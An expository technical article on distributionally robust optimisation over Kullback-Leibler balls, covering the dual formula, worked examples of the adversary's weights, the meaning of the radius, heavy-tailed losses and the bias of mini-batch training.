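# Distributionally robust optimisation with KL-constrained adversaries: what tractability costs in practice

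## The training problem and what the adversary may choose

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for training a model or making a decision when the distribution of future data is uncertain. It minimises the highest expected loss over a set of distributions, called the uncertainty set, whereas ordinary training minimises the expected loss under a single distribution. The idea comes from operations research. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in the 1950s worked out how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The name became standard after Delage and Ye used it in 2010.

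### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Let x be an input, y its label, θ the parameters of the model, and ℓ(x, y; θ) the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts y from x. The n training examples are a sample from an unknown distribution p. The empirical distribution p̂ gives each of them probability 1/n. Writing E_q for an average taken under a distribution q, ERM solves

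min over θ of E_p̂[ℓ(x, y; θ)].

A model's average loss can be low while its loss on a small part of the data is high. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) cites earlier findings that accuracy drops on text whose topic, dialect or writer's age is rare in the training data, and on images with under-represented skin colours or lighting. Sometimes the cause is a shortcut in the data. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on distribution shift in language tasks, describes datasets in which paid annotators had to write a sentence contradicting a given one, and often just added "not" or "never". Models trained by ERM on such data then fail on test sentences where a negation does not signal a contradiction.

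Suppose 95% of training examples belong to group A and 5% to group B. One model has an expected loss of 0.10 on A and 2.00 on B, which averages to 0.195. A second model has an expected loss of 0.25 on both groups. ERM selects the first model because its average loss is lower. If half of the data at deployment come from B, the first model's expected loss rises to 1.05, while the second model's stays at 0.25.

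DRO changes the objective to

min over θ of max over q in Q of E_q[ℓ(x, y; θ)],

where Q is the uncertainty set and q is any distribution in it. This is a game with two players. One sets θ; the other, the adversary, answers with the distribution in Q on which that θ has the highest expected loss. The adversary's half of the problem is the inner maximisation. In the example, let Q hold every mixture in which B's share lies between 5% and 50%. The worst-case losses are then 1.05 and 0.25, and DRO selects the second model.

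Rahimian and Mehrotra place DRO between two older methods according to the size of Q. If Q contains only one distribution, the adversary has no choice and the problem is ordinary stochastic optimisation (ERM, when that distribution is p̂). If Q contains every distribution on the possible data points, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst point, and the problem becomes classical robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities.

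The guarantee follows in one line. If the test distribution q_test lies in Q, then

E_q_test[ℓ(x, y; θ)] ≤ max over q in Q of E_q[ℓ(x, y; θ)],

because a maximum is at least as large as any of the values it ranges over. Nothing about the model enters the argument, so the bound holds for a linear classifier and a neural network alike. It is also silent once q_test leaves the set. With B's share at 80%, the first model's expected loss is 1.62, well above its supposed worst case of 1.05.

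### What the set has to satisfy

Making Q enormous would make the guarantee easy to obtain but the bound useless. Michel and colleagues therefore ask that Q contain the test distributions of interest but exclude distributions on which no model can perform well. The thesis makes the second condition slightly more precise by asking that some θ achieve low loss on the test distribution and on all of Q at once.

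A set that allows label flips can fail this condition. Let Q contain two distributions over the same inputs, one labelling every input 1 and the other labelling every input 0. For any classifier, the average of its log losses on the two distributions is at least log 2, about 0.69, so the larger loss is too. A classifier that always predicts one half attains this bound, so it is an optimal solution to DRO over Q even though it has learned nothing from the data.

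The two conditions pull against each other, and Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, put the tension into a bound. They measure the excess loss of a trained model under the test distribution when Q is a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, that is, all distributions reachable from the training distribution by moving probability mass at a total cost of at most ρ. Simplified, their bound reads

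excess loss ≤ L × (distance from the test distribution to the nearest member of Q) + C(ρ) + a remainder that does not depend on ρ.

L limits how fast the loss can change as the data move. The distance from the ball to the test distribution falls as the ball grows and is zero once the ball covers the test distribution. C(ρ), the penalty for guarding against everything else in the ball, rises with the radius. The corresponding bound for ERM has no C(ρ), but its first term contains the full distance between the training and test distributions. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that DRO beats ERM on a given problem. They do show that a badly chosen ball still incurs the penalty C(ρ), even if the test distribution lies outside it.

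Computation also limits the choice of uncertainty set, because training requires solving the inner maximisation repeatedly as θ changes. Michel and colleagues give this as the reason earlier work kept to relatively simple sets.

### Two senses of "tractable"

With continuous data, the adversary chooses among infinitely many probabilities. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem" and treat it as what distinguishes DRO from related methods. Most of their survey covers ways to replace it with a finite problem, mainly through duality.

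Take the sets that limit how far the adversary may reweight the data. Let r = q/p be the likelihood ratio, let f be a convex function with f(1) = 0, and let Q contain every q with E_p[f(r)] ≤ κ. Let f*(s) be the largest value of st − f(t) over all t ≥ 0. By that definition rs ≤ f(r) + f*(s) for every r and s. Now choose any λ > 0 and any number μ. Since r averages to 1 under p,

E_q[ℓ] = μ + λ E_p[r(ℓ − μ)/λ] ≤ μ + λκ + λ E_p[f*((ℓ − μ)/λ)].

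The right-hand side no longer contains q. Minimising it over λ and μ closes the gap under mild conditions, and the min-max problem becomes a joint minimisation over θ, λ and μ. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) states the result in this form. For the Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball, μ also drops out and the adversary's answer has a closed form, so the problem is tractable in the exact sense. The paper lists other tractable cases. Sets defined by means and covariances often lead to semidefinite programs, and Wasserstein balls lead to conic programs when the loss is piecewise concave in the data. General-purpose solvers handle both.

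Large neural networks need a weaker notion of tractability because they are trained with stochastic gradients, each computed from a small batch. For a reweighting set, the gradient of the worst-case loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual examples, and the adversary's weight for each example depends on the losses of all the others, including those outside the batch. A problem is tractable in this weaker sense if gradients from batches still lead to the right solution with a controllable error. Blanchet and colleagues cite work by Levy and co-authors that achieves this for losses convex in θ, with an amount of computation that does not depend on the sample size.

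The two senses differ in what happens when the computation stops early. In the dual form, any λ and μ give a valid upper bound if the average over p is exact, so an unfinished minimisation overstates the worst case. If an adversary trained by gradient ascent finds a bad distribution but misses the worst one, the computed loss is below the true maximum, and the guarantee no longer follows from it.

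### The kinds of shift

Whether Q covers the test distribution depends on how that distribution differs from p. The table follows the thesis in sorting shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes, and adds support shift.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation | The shares of groups in a mixture | The distribution within each group | More British and less American text |
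| Covariate | p(x) | p(y given x) | New topics gain weight, while the labelling standard stays the same |
| Label | p(y) | p(x given y) | An illness spreads, with the same symptoms |
| Conditional (or concept) | p(y given x) | Often p(x) | Translators with other conventions |
| Support | Test inputs fall where training inputs have no probability | Nothing in particular | Misspellings absent from the training text |

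These kinds overlap. When groups disagree about labels, a change in their shares also changes p(y given x). The thesis gives the example of slurs that minority speakers have reclaimed. Whether a post containing one is toxic depends on who wrote it, so for a model given only the text, the probability that such a post is toxic changes with the mix of writers.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no learner can be robust to arbitrary conditional shift, meaning changes in the relation between inputs and labels, because such changes are external to the learning procedure. The label flips above are an extreme example. A method can protect only against changes that some restriction on Q allows.

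Support shift also makes conditional shift hard to define. The support of a distribution is the set of points all of whose neighbourhoods have positive probability. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that if test inputs fall outside the training support, the training data do not determine p(y given x) there, and the usual measure of conditional shift can take any value. The paper proposes comparing each test input with nearby training inputs, which requires a notion of distance between inputs that a set defined by likelihood ratios lacks. Michel and colleagues note that a finite KL divergence keeps q within the support of p, so a KL ball of any radius excludes a support shift.

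Researchers have built uncertainty sets from different restrictions. Moment sets fix or bound means and covariances. Balls based on an f-divergence, E_p[f(r)], limit the reweighting of the training distribution. They include the KL and chi-squared balls, as well as the set for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of the data, which corresponds to capping the ratio r at 1/α. Wasserstein balls let probability mass move to new points, and balls based on an integral probability metric limit the largest gap in expectation over a chosen class of functions. Mixture sets allow only the shares of known groups or topics to vary. A neural network can also represent the adversary, in which case its architecture and training help define the set.

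### What a radius is for

Most of these sets have a radius, and the literature uses it for two purposes that call for very different values.

One purpose is to guard against sampling error. The test distribution is then p itself, but p̂, built from n examples, may differ from it. The difference disappears as n grows, so the radius should shrink too. For f-divergence balls, Blanchet and colleagues give a rate of 1/n. The reason is that, for small radii, the worst-case loss is roughly the average loss plus √(2κV/f″(1)), where V is the variance of the loss. With κ proportional to 1/n, the added term is of order 1/√n, the usual size of the error in an average.

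The other purpose is to guard against a real change of distribution. More training data do not make such a change smaller, so the radius can stay fixed. Blanchet and colleagues observe that choosing the radius is then no longer a purely statistical problem and depends on the decision maker's attitude to risk. As n grows, the trained model approaches the solution of the robust problem around the true p, which generally differs from the model with the lowest average loss.

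Calibrating a KL ball to a 95% confidence region with one degree of freedom gives a radius of about 1.92/n, which is 0.00019 for 10,000 examples. Moving group B from 5% to 50% of the data, as in the earlier example, requires a KL divergence of 0.83, more than 4,000 times that radius.

Theorems about one purpose are therefore weak evidence about the other. Li and colleagues find that most existing generalisation bounds require the radius to vanish as the sample grows. Such bounds treat DRO as a remedy for overfitting and are not evidence of robustness to shift. A vanishing radius can still be appropriate under shift if data from the new population are available. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses calibration data to correct a fitted predictor for the shift, and sets the radius to cover the remaining estimation and approximation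 errors, which shrink to zero as the calibration sample and the number of simulated scenarios grow. Without any such information, no radius is a neutral choice, since reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible, according to a result Li and colleagues cite.

### A KL ball in place of the intended set

The need for a solvable inner maximisation can determine what the adversary may choose, as a recent control problem shows. *A Distributionally Robust Optimal Control Approach for Differentially Private Dynamical Systems* (Jang, Teranishi and Kim, 2026) considers a plant that sends measurements to an untrusted remote server, which computes its control signals. The plant adds random noise to the measurements to hide its state. The noise is either Gaussian, with a variance in a given range, or Laplace, with a scale in a given range. The server is given both ranges but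 not the type of noise.

That knowledge defines the natural uncertainty set, a union of two families. The set is not convex, since a mixture of a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution is in general neither, and the paper treats the resulting min-max problem as intractable. It replaces the set with a KL ball centred on the Gaussian with the smallest permitted variance and large enough to contain every permitted distribution. Duality then turns the problem into risk-sensitive control, a known problem that minimises an average of exponentiated costs. This has a closed-form solution for a fixed value of one multiplier, so only a search over that multiplier remains.

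The guarantee still holds because the ball contains the intended set. The drawback is that the ball also contains distributions outside that set. In the paper's numerical example, the radius is 1.817. By the paper's formula, the Gaussian members alone would need a radius of only about 0.19, so almost all of the radius is there to include the Laplace members. A ball of that size includes Gaussian noise with a variance about 70% above the minimum, although the variance of the plant's noise never exceeds the minimum by more than 20%. It also includes correlated noise and noise with a constant bias, which the plant would never add.

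In simulations with 10,000 runs at each of 12 noise levels for both types of noise, the robust controller had a lower 95th percentile and maximum cost than a standard controller designed for the central Gaussian, but a slightly higher average cost. Jang and colleagues had no way to compute the optimal controller for the original set, so the performance lost through the substitution itself remains unmeasured. They note that another centre might allow a smaller radius, and that they chose theirs for analytical convenience.

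## The Kullback-Leibler ball and its exact worst case

Jang and colleagues could solve their control problem once they had put a KL ball in place of the original set, because the worst case over such a ball has an exact formula. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution q from the training distribution p is

KL(q||p) = E_q[log(q/p)] = E_p[r log r], with r = q/p,

where log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. It belongs to the family E_p[f(r)], with f(t) = t log t. The KL ball of radius κ contains every q with KL(q||p) ≤ κ.

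Balls of this kind answered a weakness of moment sets. Very different distributions can share the same mean and covariance, so a moment set always admits some implausible members. Kuhn and colleagues give this as the reason Ben-Tal and co-authors, in 2013, built sets around a reference distribution instead. Early models of this type assumed a finite number of possible outcomes. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, dropped that assumption and derived the worst case for discrete and continuous distributions alike:

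max over q in the ball of E_q[ℓ] = min over λ > 0 of { λκ + λ log E_p[exp(ℓ/λ)] }.

Here ℓ is the current model's loss and λ is the temperature. At the minimising λ, the worst-case distribution q* is proportional to p·exp(ℓ/λ). This reweighting, called exponential tilting, gives more weight to examples with higher loss, and a lower temperature makes the weights rise more steeply with loss.

### Why one number is enough

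Hu and Hong treat the likelihood ratio r as the unknown. The constraint E_p[r log r] ≤ κ is convex in r and the objective E_p[rℓ] is linear, so Lagrangian duality applies. A shorter route to the same formula starts from the tilted distribution. For any λ > 0 with a finite Z(λ) = E_p[exp(ℓ/λ)], let

q_λ = p·exp(ℓ/λ) / Z(λ).

Then log(q/q_λ) = log(q/p) − ℓ/λ + log Z(λ) for any q. Averaging under q, multiplying by λ and rearranging gives

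E_q[ℓ] = λ KL(q||p) + λ log Z(λ) − λ KL(q||q_λ).

The last divergence cannot be negative, and the first is at most κ for any q in the ball. Hence

E_q[ℓ] ≤ λκ + λ log Z(λ)

for every q in the ball and every λ. The best such bound comes from minimising the right-hand side, whose derivative with respect to λ is κ − KL(q_λ||p). Where the derivative is zero, q_λ lies exactly on the edge of the ball. Both inequalities then become equalities for q = q_λ, so the bound is attained and q_λ is the worst distribution.

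For a finite sample, KL(q_λ||p) rises continuously from zero as λ falls from infinity. Its limit as λ approaches zero is log(1/m), where m is the share of examples with the highest loss. For any radius below this limit, the divergence therefore equals the radius at some temperature λ. With a larger radius, the adversary puts all the probability on the highest-loss examples, and the worst case equals their loss.

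The search over infinitely many probabilities reduces to a search over one number, λ, because p and the losses determine everything else about the worst-case weights. For any two examples, the reweighting multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under p by exp((ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)/λ), so the losses set its pattern and λ sets its strength. The second number in the general dual, μ, drops out because subtracting it from every loss rescales all the exponential weights by the same factor, and dividing by Z(λ) removes that factor.

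Training then minimises λκ + λ log E_p[exp(ℓ(x, y; θ)/λ)] over θ and λ together. If the loss is convex in θ, the whole expression is convex in θ and λ jointly. Hu and Hong conclude that KL-constrained problems are often no harder than the problems from which they start. A neural network loses the convexity, but the formula for the inner maximisation still holds at each θ. (Estimating the average inside the logarithm from a mini-batch is a separate difficulty.)

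When the loss has a suitable structure, for instance when it is linear in the decision, a general-purpose solver can handle the problem directly. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (Kocuk, 2020) uses the exponential cone, which is the closure of the set of triples (a, b, c) with b > 0 and b·exp(a/b) ≤ c. The condition λ log E_p[exp(ℓ/λ)] ≤ s is equivalent to E_p[λ exp((ℓ − s)/λ)] ≤ λ. Each training example i then supplies one triple (ℓ_i − s, λ, u_i) in the cone, and a single linear constraint keeps the average of the u_i at most λ. Kocuk derives the reformulation through conic duality, so its constraints use the dual of this cone.

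Finance has its own name for the worst case over a KL ball. The entropic value at risk (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2011, comes from Chernoff's inequality,

P(ℓ ≥ a) ≤ exp(−a/λ) E_p[exp(ℓ/λ)].

For any λ > 0, the Chernoff bound is P_p(ℓ ≥ a) ≤ exp(−a/λ) E_p[exp(ℓ/λ)]. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for a gives λ log E_p[exp(ℓ/λ)] + λ log(1/α). The minimum of this expression over λ is the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), and it equals the KL dual with κ = log(1/α). EVaR is an upper bound on CVaR at the same level α because the CVaR set lies inside the KL ball. Every q in the CVaR set has density ratio r = q/p ≤ 1/α, so KL(q||p) = E_q[log r] is at most log(1/α).

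### Where the adversary puts the weight

Suppose 85% of the training examples belong to a majority group and have a loss of 0.2, 10% belong to a minority group and have a loss of 1.5, and 5% are mislabelled and have a loss of 4. The average loss is 0.52. At λ = 1, exponential tilting multiplies the three shares by exp(0.2) = 1.22, exp(1.5) = 4.48 and exp(4) = 54.60, which gives 1.04, 0.45 and 2.73. Dividing by their sum, 4.22, gives new shares of 24.6%, 10.6% and 64.7%. The expected loss rises to 2.80, and the divergence is 2.80 − log 4.22 = 1.36.

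| Temperature λ | KL(q_λ‖p) | Majority | Minority | Mislabelled | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no adversary) | 0 | 85.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 76.0% | 12.4% | 11.6% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 61.8% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 1.30 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 24.6% | 10.6% | 64.7% | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.84 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 97.8% | 3.94 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.00 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.00 |

At λ = 1 the mislabelled examples have 13 times their original weight, while the minority's share has hardly changed. An example gains weight relative to p only if its loss exceeds λ log Z(λ), which is 1.44 here, and the minority's loss is only slightly higher, at 1.5.

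Changing the radius does not help much. As the temperature falls, a group's share grows only while its loss is above the average under the tilted distribution. That average passes the minority's loss of 1.5 at a temperature of about 1.75, and the minority's share shrinks as the temperature falls further. Its share is therefore at most about 14%, whatever the radius. Removing the mislabelled examples and keeping the radius at 1.36 could raise the minority's share to about 81%.

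The same weights apply to the gradients in a training step. At λ = 1, nearly two thirds of the weight would fall on mislabelled examples, so the step would push the model towards reproducing the errors. The adversary's weights depend only on the losses, so a hard example with a loss of 4 gets the same weight as a mislabelled one with that loss. Existing remedies for outliers change the uncertainty set or the loss.

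### What a given radius contains

Take a subpopulation with share α and let q be the training distribution restricted to it. The likelihood ratio is then 1/α inside the subpopulation and 0 outside, so

KL(q||p) = log(1/α).

A group that makes up 10% of the data lies at a divergence of log 10, about 2.30. More generally, a ball of radius κ contains every subpopulation whose share of the data is at least exp(−κ). Nobody needs to identify these subpopulations beforehand, which is an advantage over sets that require group labels. But a ball with a small radius gives minorities little protection. For κ = 0.1, a subpopulation must make up at least 90% of the data to be in the ball on its own.

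Many real shifts change a group's share without removing everyone else. If a group goes from share α to share s, and the distribution inside the group and outside it stays as it was, the divergence is

s log(s/α) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − α)).

Solving for s gives the largest share that a group can reach at a given radius.

| Share in training | Largest share at κ = 0.1 | At κ = 0.5 | At κ = 1 | Radius at which the group can stand alone |
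|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 50% | 69% | 2.30 |
| 5% | 17% | 38% | 56% | 3.00 |
| 1% | 8% | 22% | 36% | 4.61 |

These figures give a practical meaning to the radius, which is otherwise hard to interpret. Hu and Hong list the lack of practical guidance on the radius as a limitation of their method. They note that a confidence set can supply a value when there are finitely many outcomes, but they knew of no such result for continuous distributions. Such values are small. The radius of 1.92/n from the previous section, for example, lets the adversary discard only about two of the n examples, regardless of sample size.

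Training against the worst case in a ball may not prepare a model for every shift the ball contains. In the three-group example, a ball of radius log 10 contains the distribution made up only of the minority, whose expected loss is 1.5. The worst distribution in the ball has 88% mislabelled examples and only 5% minority examples, and its expected loss is 3.60. This bound holds for the minority, since 1.5 is below 3.60, but the training objective depends mainly on the mislabelled examples. CVaR at α = 10% caps r, which prevents the adversary from concentrating as much on the mislabelled examples. Its value is 2.75, the average loss over all the mislabelled examples and half of the minority.

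Increasing the radius also has no effect beyond a certain point. Kocuk shows that the largest possible divergence for a reweighting of a finite sample is log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest probability of any point. With n equally weighted examples this is log n, or 9.21 for 10,000 examples. A ball of that radius contains every reweighting of the sample, including the one that puts all the probability on a single example, so DRO becomes classical robust optimisation over the training points.

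### When the ball changes only the bound

A KL ball need not change the trained model. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The misclassified examples then behave like a group whose share is the error rate, so at κ = 0.1 the adversary can raise an error rate of 10% to 26%. The worst-case error rate rises with the ordinary one until the worst case reaches 100%, so a classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate also has the lowest worst-case error rate. Hu and Hong prove more generally that minimising the worst-case probability of an event over a KL ball is essentially the same problem as minimising its ordinary probability. Similarly, requiring a condition to hold with a given probability across the whole ball is equivalent to requiring a higher probability under the original distribution. KL-constrained training can therefore produce a different classifier only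 because it uses a graded loss, such as the log loss, which counts some errors as worse than others.

Sharifi Kolarijani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis*, report a comparable result in control. They choose a linear feedback rule for a system subject to zero-mean random disturbances that are independent over time. The long-run cost is linear in the disturbance covariance, and the rule that is optimal in the standard problem minimises that cost for every covariance, including whichever one the adversary selects. This holds whether the adversary is restricted to a KL ball, a Wasserstein ball or a ball defined directly on covariances. The choice of ball affects only the cost that the designer can guarantee.

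### Small radii

When κ is small, the minimising temperature is high and the losses enter the exponential only as small numbers. Let m be the mean of the loss and V its variance under p. A second-order expansion gives

λ log E_p[exp(ℓ/λ)] ≈ m + V/(2λ).

The dual then asks for the minimum of m + λκ + V/(2λ). This lies at λ = √(V/(2κ)), and the worst-case loss is approximately

m + √(2κV).

This is the general small-radius formula of the previous section with f″(1) = 1. To this order, the penalty from a KL ball depends on the loss distribution only through its standard deviation. If the loss is Gaussian, the expansion has no further terms, so the formula is exact at any radius. Hu and Hong treat a loss that is linear in Gaussian data, where the worst distribution is again Gaussian, with a shifted mean and the same covariance.

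For skewed losses the approximation deteriorates quickly as κ grows. The next term in the expansion is κ times the third central moment divided by 3V, which is positive when the loss has a long upper tail. In the three-group example, where V is 0.79, the approximation gives 0.646 at κ = 0.01 against an exact worst case of 0.654, and 0.92 at κ = 0.1 against 1.00. At κ = 1.36 it seriously understates the worst case, giving 1.98 against 2.80.

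Because of the square root, even a small ball can have a noticeable effect. In the example, a radius of 0.01 raises the expected loss by about a quarter. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (Papamichalis, Ruane and colleagues, 2026) derives the same square-root growth for Bayesian models of networks, where the KL ball surrounds the posterior distribution of the model's parameters. The decisions in that setting depend on quantities such as how easily a network breaks into disconnected pieces. Close to the threshold at which the network breaks up, the leading term grows like the fourth power of the inverse distance to the threshold, so a small fixed radius does not guarantee that the worst case is close to the average.

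### Heavy tails

The dual formula requires E_p[exp(ℓ/λ)] to be finite for at least one temperature λ. Bounded losses satisfy this condition at every temperature. Whether unbounded losses satisfy it depends on how fast the upper tail of the loss falls off.

Quadratic losses on Gaussian data are a borderline case, which Sharifi Kolarijani and colleagues work out for their control problem. In one dimension, let w be Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², and let the loss be w². The average of exp(w²/λ) is (1 − 2σ²/λ)^(−1/2) if the temperature λ is above 2σ², and infinite otherwise. The best λ always exists above 2σ², and the corresponding worst distribution is a Gaussian with mean zero and the larger variance σ²/(1 − 2σ²/λ).

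With heavier tails, the average of exp(ℓ/λ) is infinite at every temperature λ. For example, suppose the loss exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1. This Pareto distribution has a mean of only 1.5 and a variance of only 0.75, but exp(ℓ/λ) grows faster than any power of ℓ, which outweighs the 1/t³ decay of the tail. Hu and Hong prove that the worst-case loss is then infinite for every positive radius.

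The worst-case expected loss is unbounded because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and in a heavy tail the loss grows much faster than that logarithm. Suppose the adversary raises the probability of a loss above t from 1/t³ to κ/(3 log t). For large t, the divergence is then less than κ, since the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is at most 3 log t. The average loss above t is 1.5t, so these losses contribute κt/(2 log t) to the expected loss, which grows without limit as t increases. With κ = 0.001 and t equal to one million, the expected loss is above 36.

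The average of exp(ℓ/λ) over n examples is always finite, so software will return a value for the worst case. But for a heavy-tailed loss and a fixed radius, this value does not converge as n grows, because the true worst case is infinite. Hu and Hong add that many other distance measures have the same problem. Whenever KL bounds a distance from above, a ball in that distance contains a KL ball, so the worst case over the larger ball is infinite too.

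### Only reweightings of the sample

A KL ball excludes support shift, as Michel and colleagues observed. Every q in the ball must be absolutely continuous with respect to p, which means that q gives no probability to any set to which p gives none. When the ball is centred on p̂, q can put probability only on the n training examples, so the adversary can only choose n weights that sum to one.

If the data are continuous, the true distribution gives zero probability to any finite set of points. It therefore lies outside every KL ball around p̂, even when the test and training data come from the same distribution. Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, describe the ball as a confidence set that has zero probability of covering a continuous distribution, however large its radius. The simple guarantee from the previous section requires the test distribution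 to be in Q, so with continuous data it never applies to such a ball.

Statistical theory avoids this problem by requiring only that, with high probability, the worst-case loss over the ball be at least as high as the true expected loss. This can hold even when the true distribution lies outside the ball. For a real shift, the relevant ball is centred on the true p, and it does contain continuous distributions. The sample is then used to estimate the average of exp(ℓ/λ) in the dual, and the guarantee is only as good as that estimate.

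### The reverse divergence

KL is not symmetric, and some papers constrain KL(p||q) = E_p[−log r] instead. Then p must be absolutely continuous with respect to q, so the adversary must leave some probability on every point of the training distribution but may also put probability on new points. A ball of radius κ contains every mixture of p with another distribution whose share is at most 1 − exp(−κ), which is 9.5% for κ = 0.1. However, no ball of finite radius contains the distribution of a minority group on its own, because that would require removing everyone else.

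The dual changes as well. Van Parys and Zwart state it for a non-negative revenue whose mean they want to bound from below. Translated to a loss that cannot exceed B at any possible data point, the worst case is

min over η ≥ B of { η − exp(−κ)·exp(E_p[log(η − ℓ)]) }.

A logarithm now replaces the exponential. Each training example has the likelihood ratio ν/(η − ℓ), where ν = exp(−κ)·exp(E_p[log(η − ℓ)]). If the resulting probabilities sum to less than one at η = B, the adversary places the remaining probability on a point with loss B, which need not occur in the sample.

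The result depends heavily on B. In the three-group example with a radius of 1.36, if no possible data point has a loss above 4, the shares become 17% majority, 3% minority and 80% mislabelled, with an expected loss of 3.29. The minority therefore fares even worse than under KL(q||p). If an unseen point could have a loss of 10, about 74% of the probability moves to that point and the worst-case expected loss rises to 7.58. With no upper limit on the loss and no restriction on where new points may lie, the worst case is infinite at every radius.

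The argument for this direction of the divergence concerns sampling error. By Sanov's theorem, the probability that n draws from a distribution q produce an empirical distribution close to p̂ falls roughly like exp(−n KL(p̂||q)). The ball around p̂ therefore contains the distributions that could plausibly have generated the sample. Van Parys and Zwart show that the worst-case mean revenue over this ball is, up to a slight rescaling of the radius, the least conservative estimate among those that limit the probability of overstatement at the same exponential rate. Their theorem covers heavy-tailed revenues. It does not conflict with Hu and Hong's result, because the heavy tail in the theorem consists of high revenues, while the harmful low revenues are bounded below by zero.

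For small radii, both directions give approximately the same worst case, which is the mean minus √(2κ) standard deviations. Van Parys and Zwart find that this approximation behaves differently from the exact KL estimate when revenues have heavy tails. A single revenue of size dn in a sample of n raises the mean by d and the standard deviation by about d√n, so the amount subtracted grows by about d√(2nκ). Once nκ is well above one half, an unusually good observation therefore lowers the approximate estimate. In their simulations with Pareto revenues, the probability of understating the mean by more than 0.3 fell exponentially with n for the exact KL estimate, and more slowly for the approximation.

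## Solving the KL problem with mini-batches

For a linear model, a convex solver can solve the KL dual directly. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python library that does this for linear and kernel models. With 10,000 examples, its accelerated version takes 2.25 seconds on average, compared with 32.23 seconds without acceleration. For neural networks and tree ensembles, the library offers only approximate methods.

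The difficulty lies in the gradient. For a fixed temperature λ, differentiating the dual with respect to θ gives

∇ λ log E_p[exp(ℓ/λ)] = E_p[exp(ℓ/λ) ∇ℓ] / E_p[exp(ℓ/λ)].

The denominator is the normaliser Z(λ), which makes the adversary's weights sum to one. Computing it exactly requires the current loss of every training example, and these losses change with each training step. Replacing the averages in the numerator and denominator with averages over the current batch avoids this computation, and the weights become a softmax of the losses in the batch. However, the ratio of the two batch averages does not on average equal the ratio of the full averages.

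### How large the bias can be

Suppose 1% of the training examples have a loss of 5, the rest have a loss of 0, and λ = 1. Since exp(5) is 148.4, the normaliser is 0.99 + 1.48 = 2.47. The rare examples contribute 1.48 of this, so the exact adversary gives them 60% of the weight.

With batches of ten, about 90% of batches contain no rare example. In those batches all ten losses are equal, so the softmax is uniform and the step is an ordinary ERM step. In a batch with one rare example, that example gets 94% of the weight. Averaged over all batches, the rare examples get only 9% of the weight.

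| Batch size | Batches with no rare example | Average of log Z computed in the batch | Average weight on rare examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.27 | 9% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.73 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.89 | 58% |
| Whole training set | – | 0.91 | 60% |

The batch version of the dual is too low on average because the logarithm is concave, so it is no longer a reliable upper bound on the worst-case loss. In effect, the adversary can move weight between examples in the same batch but not between batches, so a batch of easy examples counts as much as a batch of hard ones.

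For large batches of size b, the shortfall in log Z is about (E_p[r²] − 1)/(2b), where r is the exact adversary's likelihood ratio. The numerator, which is 35 in the example, equals the variance of exp(ℓ/λ) divided by Z², so estimating the normaliser to within 10% (one standard error) would take about 3,500 examples. A lower temperature concentrates the weights and usually increases the bias and the noise.

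The simplest remedy is to increase the batch size. Levy and co-authors analysed softmax weights within each batch for convex losses. *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports their result: getting within ε of the optimum over a KL ball takes batches of order 1/ε and of order 1/ε³ examples in total. Halving the error therefore doubles the batch size and multiplies the number of processed examples by eight.

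### Taking the average out of the logarithm

At a fixed temperature, minimising log E_p[exp(ℓ/λ)] is the same as minimising E_p[exp(ℓ/λ)], because the logarithm is increasing. Batch gradients of the second expression are unbiased. They are also very noisy, since a rare example in the case above enters with a factor of 148 and the others with a factor of 1. Low temperatures cause numerical overflow as well. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, point out that at a temperature of 0.01, an exponent numerator of only 0.89 exceeds the range of single-precision numbers. (A softmax avoids overflow by subtracting the largest loss in the batch from all of them, which leaves the weights unchanged. Without a denominator, this correction is not available.)

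Another way to remove the logarithm is to restore the second dual variable, μ, which drops out of the exact solution. Apart from the term λκ, the objective is then

μ + λ E_p[exp((ℓ − μ)/λ − 1)].

Minimising over μ recovers λ log Z(λ). The objective is now an average over examples, so training can update θ and μ together with unbiased mini-batch gradients. Each example's weight is exp((ℓ − μ)/λ − 1), which has no upper limit, so an unexpectedly hard example can still cause a destructive step.

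Gladin and colleagues limit this weight by changing the divergence. Their "Safe KL" divergence leads, up to a constant, to the objective

α + (λ/δ) E_p[log(1 + δ exp((ℓ − α)/λ))],

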